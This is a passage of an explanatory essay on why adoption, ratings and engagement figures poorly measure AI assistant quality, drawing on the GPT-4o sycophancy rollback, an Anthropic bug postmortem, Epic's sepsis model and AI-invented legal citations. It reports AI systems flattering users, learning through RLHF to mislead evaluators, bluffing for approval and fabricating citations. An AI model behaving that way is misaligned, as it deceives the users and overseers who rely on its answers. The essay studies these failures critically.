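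Spending more time on review doesn't help engineers much if they can't recognise the errors that matter. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study based on developers' accounts of their own work, argues that developers have little evidence of how well coding assistants handle security, yet trust them highly. Even professionals can therefore be in much the same position as the shopkeeper with her password page.

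Engineers can also be strict about checking an AI's code while depending on AI in other ways. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners. Most said they wouldn't be comfortable putting AI-generated code into a live system without human review. Yet about half said they often or very often turned to AI before documentation or colleagues, though senior engineers did so noticeably less than others.

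Both answers can be true, since a person can ask an AI first and still review what it writes. But an engineer would also use documentation and colleagues to check the AI. If she reads the documentation less and asks the AI to explain its own code, her review may depend on the same AI that wrote the code. The survey can't show whether this happens, because it collected self-reports at one point in time and didn't observe any reviews.

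When asked how a day without AI would affect them, 45 of the 119 engineers described slower or less efficient work, and 35 said it would make little or no difference. Nineteen gave answers that suggested overreliance, such as waiting until the AI came back. Most of the engineers evidently believed they could still do the work themselves, though the news study shows that people can misjudge how well they would do.

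*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis from Eindhoven (2025), combines experiments with interviews of logistics professionals who had worked with an AI planning tool for several years. In one experiment, people planned deliveries with an AI over four sessions in two weeks, while its performance changed. Other experiments used repeated legal decisions, including one that compared early errors with late ones.

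Trust and reliance changed differently over time. Early experiences sometimes anchored people's behaviour, so when the system's performance changed, they temporarily relied on it too much or too little. The shopkeeper's six clean invoices could have a similar effect.

The thesis also found that people became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they grew familiar with it, and cautions that this may not always be appropriate. Some tolerance is justified by Bayes' rule. If the shopkeeper had checked 200 invoices and found them all correct, one error would raise her estimate of the AI's error rate only from about 0.5% to 0.9%, and she would be right to carry on without checking. If she had checked only six and assumed the other 194 were correct, she would be just as tolerant of the error but have far less reason to be.

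## What usage figures tell developers and new users

A single user's decision to keep or discard an answer is hard to interpret, but a developer can count millions of such decisions. In totals that large, one person's mood or luck hardly matters. But adding up choices doesn't remove influences that push many users in the same direction, such as a low price or a friendly tone. Each of the main figures a developer can record may rise without any improvement in the answers:

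| Figure | What it counts | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Answers that users keep or act on | Users check less or ask easier questions |
| Ratings | Thumbs up and down, or stars | Flattery, polished writing |
| Retention | Users who come back | Habit, an employer's orders |
| Switching | Users who arrive from a rival | A lower price, being the default on a new phone |
| Votes between models | Which of two answers people prefer | Length, confidence, agreement with the voter |

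Acceptance can also fall when an assistant gets better. Suppose users keep 90% of an old assistant's answers to easy questions and 50% of its answers to hard ones. If 80% of their questions are easy, its overall acceptance rate is 82%. Users keep more of its replacement's answers to both kinds of question, 95% for easy ones and 60% for hard ones. Because the replacement is better, they bring it harder work, and only 40% of their questions are now easy, so the overall acceptance rate falls to 74%.

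A new user sees fewer of these figures, mostly star ratings, subscriber numbers and leaderboards such as LMArena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Subscriber numbers are especially hard to interpret because 10,000 subscribers could reflect 10,000 people's separate judgments of an assistant or a single judgment by a company that installed it for 10,000 employees. When screening breaks down, even 10,000 separate choices add nothing to what the first few revealed.

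### What engagement and reviews leave out

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a platform that tries to please its users but can observe only how much they use it. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. She may keep scrolling because the next item is tempting, even though on reflection she would rather have stopped. The platform can't tell from a long session which side it has served, so maximising engagement can leave her worse off.

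Their model is about media, where heavy use may reflect temptation. A long session with an AI assistant may instead mean that the earlier answers didn't work. If one assistant fixes the shopkeeper's page in one reply and another takes six, she sends the second six times as many messages, so a developer who compared them by message count would prefer the worse assistant.

Reviews have a different problem, which Acemoglu and his co-authors analyse in *Learning from Reviews*. Customers in their model read earlier reviews, decide whether to buy, and may then write their own. Because people mostly buy what they expect to like, the reviews reflect the buyers' tastes as well as the product's quality. For instance, enthusiasts might give a bad assistant four stars and a good one five, while ordinary users would give them two and four. A bad assistant reviewed only by enthusiasts would then have the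 same four-star average as a good one reviewed only by ordinary users.

The customers in the model understand this and correct for it, and under suitable conditions they still learn how good the product is. They learn faster when the rating system is finer. Someone choosing an AI assistant usually can't make the correction, because a four-star average doesn't show who gave the ratings.

Departures distort ratings too. Suppose 30% of an assistant's users know enough to catch its mistakes and give it 2 stars, while the rest give it 4.5. The average is 3.75. If the knowledgeable users leave and the site shows only recent ratings, the average rises to 4.5 even though the assistant has not improved.

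### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how good usage figures helped a bad update to GPT-4o get released. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. For this update, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

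Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model through prepared questions, generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so it had no figures on the problem to weigh against the favourable results. It launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

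The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

User feedback supported the launch of the GPT‑4o update and then, within three days, contributed to its withdrawal. OpenAI doesn't specify which figures changed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may well give one flattering reply a thumbs-up, but after twenty she may notice that the model praises everything. The A/B tests also covered few people, whereas after launch everyone had the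 new version and could compare experiences.

Users can see a change in tone for themselves. If the update had instead made the model worse at password security, three days of feedback would probably not have revealed it. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promising to let qualitative warnings block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

### What training on approval rewards

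User approval can favour a misleading answer over an honest one. As a hypothetical example, suppose users approve of 50% of an assistant's answers when it admits it doesn't know something. When it bluffs instead, they approve of 70% of the answers if they don't notice the error and 10% if they do. If users notice one error in five, they approve of 58% of bluffs, so training on approval teaches the assistant to bluff. Admitting ignorance gets more approval only if users notice more than a third of the errors.

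Even paid evaluators can miss a lot. Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human approval made models better at convincing evaluators who had limited time, but no better at the tasks. The evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the training than before it. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

A more recent analysis put the prompts behind 50 published quirks of language models to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, nearly half the quirks had mostly disappeared. Three had become stronger, including the tendency to approve of users' preferences. One would expect this pattern if developers fix the faults that users complain about and keep the ones users enjoy. But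 the analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review and doesn't establish why any quirk grew or faded.

Advice can also get high ratings without having much effect on what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or to decide without advice.

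People rated the AI far above the human advisers, with a gap of 0.92 standard deviations on trustworthiness. If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 74% of the time, a random person who had talked to the AI would give a higher rating than a random person who had talked to a human. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that advice made no difference is only weak to moderate, so a modest effect remains possible.

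"Prefer" here refers to ratings, since nobody chose an adviser. The human advisers were untrained strangers who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI. A good charity adviser might have scored much better.

The AI's recommendations may explain why such a popular adviser changed so little. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. Maier and colleagues think it had adapted to the person it was talking to. It affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. People rated both kinds of adviser as less manipulative the more the advisers seemed to agree with them. A developer who saw only the ratings would know that people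 liked the adviser but not whether it had helped them decide.

### When users do notice a fault

Users sometimes notice problems that a developer's own tests miss. In August 2025, users began to complain, correctly, that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word.

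Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User complaints eventually revealed it, but slowly. The first bug appeared on 5 August, when it affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, and the early reports looked like the usual complaints. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. A routine change on 29 August then sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of that model's requests. Anthropic fixed the bug on 4 September.

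A rough calculation shows why a small fault is so hard to detect from complaints. If users normally complain about 5% of answers and would complain about 25% of degraded ones, a fault in 0.8% of answers raises the complaint rate to only 5.16%. A fault in 16% of answers raises it to 8.2%, which is easy to notice. An average also hides how unevenly a fault affects users. Users whose requests went to the wrong server tended to be sent back there, so some repeatedly got degraded answers while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic describes the resulting reports as confusing and contradictory.

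These users had two advantages that the shopkeeper lacks. Many were programmers, who find out quickly when code doesn't run. They also remembered how the model had performed in July. Complaints rose because quality changed, and they would not have risen this way if the model had been equally poor from its first day.

Switching between assistants is a late signal of unreliability, though it might seem a stronger one than a complaint because it takes the user some effort. If users notice one wrong answer in ten and leave after noticing three, an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time loses a typical user after 300 questions, and one that is wrong 5% of the time after 600. At five questions a day, that takes two months for the first assistant and four for the second, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

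People also switch for reasons other than accuracy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. GPT-5 scored higher on standard tests, so these users probably missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. To learn how well switching tracks accuracy, a developer could randomly assign users to models that differ in accuracy but not in manner, and count how many leave each one.

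### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

A tool can also spread because the people who use it aren't the ones who choose it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records and alerts staff when the risk is high.

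Researchers in Michigan published an independent test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, when hundreds of hospitals already used it. They measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports a result of 63% over nearly 40,000 hospital stays, compared with 76% to 83% on Epic's own fact sheet. Jercich adds in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on.

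The company had a point, because results differed greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results ranging from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83%. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One hospital's satisfaction with the model was therefore poor evidence that it would work well in another, even though more than half of American hospitals used it.

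Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which learns from each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found that it ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time. TechTarget describes a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's tools that found a lower average for the sepsis model, 65%. But the review searched for studies from 2018 onwards, so the old version probably pulled the average down.

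Even the new version raises many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 80% of them and 15% of the others, it flags 40 patients correctly and about 143 wrongly. Only about one alert in five is right. The four-system study found the same kind of problem and advises hospitals to test the model on their own patients before relying on it.

The first version more likely lasted because feedback to the buyer was weak than because users were inexperienced. Hospital staff saw its alerts every day and usually found out what was wrong with their patients. Nurses and doctors could ignore alerts they distrusted, but the hospital had chosen the software, often without testing it locally. A count of hospitals that had installed the model would have included those where staff ignored it. Its misses were also harder to notice than its false alarms, because nobody gets a message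 saying that an alert should have come. Epic improved the model after outsiders published their tests, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the tests prompted the changes.

### Fabricated citations in court

A fabricated court case is much easier to catch than a missed diagnosis, because anyone with access to legal records can look it up, and opposing lawyers have good reason to. Yet false citations have kept appearing in filings since a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for submitting them in 2023.

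Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

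The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models, and he doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

Part of the decline may come from cases being added to the database late. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the database held 2,203 cases in October 2026, of which 1,264 were from that year. The other 939 were from earlier years, about a third more than the 712 on record at the end of 2025, so many decisions were evidently added months after they were made. If late entries raised the third quarter's figure by 23% and left the first quarter's unchanged, the decline between them would disappear.

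In tests, newer models have not always invented fewer citations. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The earliest models invented about 25% of their citations and a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o only 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. The problem may have shrunk again since, because the newest models in the analysis that UA.News describes hardly ever invented academic references, but that analysis did not check legal citations.

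**New users** seem to account for most of the cases in which lawyers submitted AI-tainted filings. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Only five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and those five accounted for about 12 of the 114. In many cases the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools could be wrong. About 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, so there may have been no colleague to pass on a warning. An individual may well learn from being caught without that lesson reaching the next new user.

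Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the people in the database have no lawyer. Someone who goes to court only once has little chance to learn from a first mistake. The number of new users is also growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

**Hidden errors** matter even here, because a quick check is less likely to find an error when the model is better. If a brief has 20 citations, each equally likely to be invented, there is a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate that at least one is. But a lawyer who looks up three of them has an 82% chance of finding all three genuine, compared with 42% for the earliest models. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

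The court database is large partly because courts check for errors. Outside the courts, no opponent is looking for them, and many more survive. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 point to works that don't exist. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

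Weak penalties probably explain less, mainly because a penalty can't deter somebody who doesn't know that the tool invents cases. Some judges have written, however, that lighter sanctions weren't deterring people. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries involving lawyers and found a median payment of $3,000 among those that recorded one. If checking a brief costs a lawyer $600 of her time, a $3,000 penalty makes the check worthwhile only when her chance of paying it exceeds 20%. This calculation leaves out embarrassment and the risk to her licence, and courts recorded a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries.

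A few people do carry on after a warning. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer who filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. He was ordered to explain himself, but his response contained another false citation, and a third document contained one more. He had run the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. The judge entered judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay nearly $40,000.

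More lawyers use AI each year, so the decline, if it is real, didn't come from lawyers abandoning the tools. Charlotin attributes it to developers correcting the fault. A new user who checked the adoption figures would have seen growth both in 2023, when the models were inventing a quarter of their citations, and in 2026, when they were inventing far fewer.

### Usage figures and independent tests

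An independent test can measure what adoption figures don't, because the tester chooses which answers to check. She can include answers that users rejected, look up every citation instead of three, and give every model the same 92 prompts. A lawyer could not have learned from her own practice that GPT-5.1 invented citations five times as often as a model from the year before.

But tests detect only the kinds of problems they were designed to look for. OpenAI's evaluations missed sycophancy because none measured it, and Anthropic's missed a decline that its customers noticed. Usage data, particularly complaints that describe what went wrong, are more useful for finding problems that developers didn't anticipate. They work best as leads for further testing. For instance, a rise in complaints about one kind of task can prompt the developer to test that task directly.

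A buyer who compares two percentages also needs to know whether the testers counted the same thing. The sepsis model updates each patient's score throughout a hospital stay. One common method judges the model by the patient's highest score, which could credit it for a warning that came after treatment had begun. The Michigan researchers excluded alerts that came after a doctor had intervened.

Independent testing is valuable, as the gap between Epic's fact sheet and the Michigan result suggests, but an outsider may test a product in a way that no careful customer would use it. Customers who test the product on their own cases avoid relying on either the developer's figures or an unrealistic test. A hospital can do this because it has thousands of past patients whose outcomes it knows, but a self-represented litigant has only one case and no subscription to a legal database.

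Automated checkers could help her, though so far they make many mistakes. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find planted errors in legal briefs. It found 84% of them, but judging by its overall score, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It caught only about half of the wrong page numbers. Part of the difficulty was that the records needed to verify a citation were sometimes behind a paywall. The Free Law Project, a non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers free tools for checking citations against court records, so a litigant can at least find out whether a case exists.

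For most other advice, a new user has to rely on published tests. A developer is well placed to run such a test. It could take a random sample of real questions, with users' permission, and pay outside experts to grade the answers without telling them which model wrote each answer or whether the user kept it. The share of password pages in that sample that an expert broke into would be far more useful to the shopkeeper's friend than the number of shops that had put one online.
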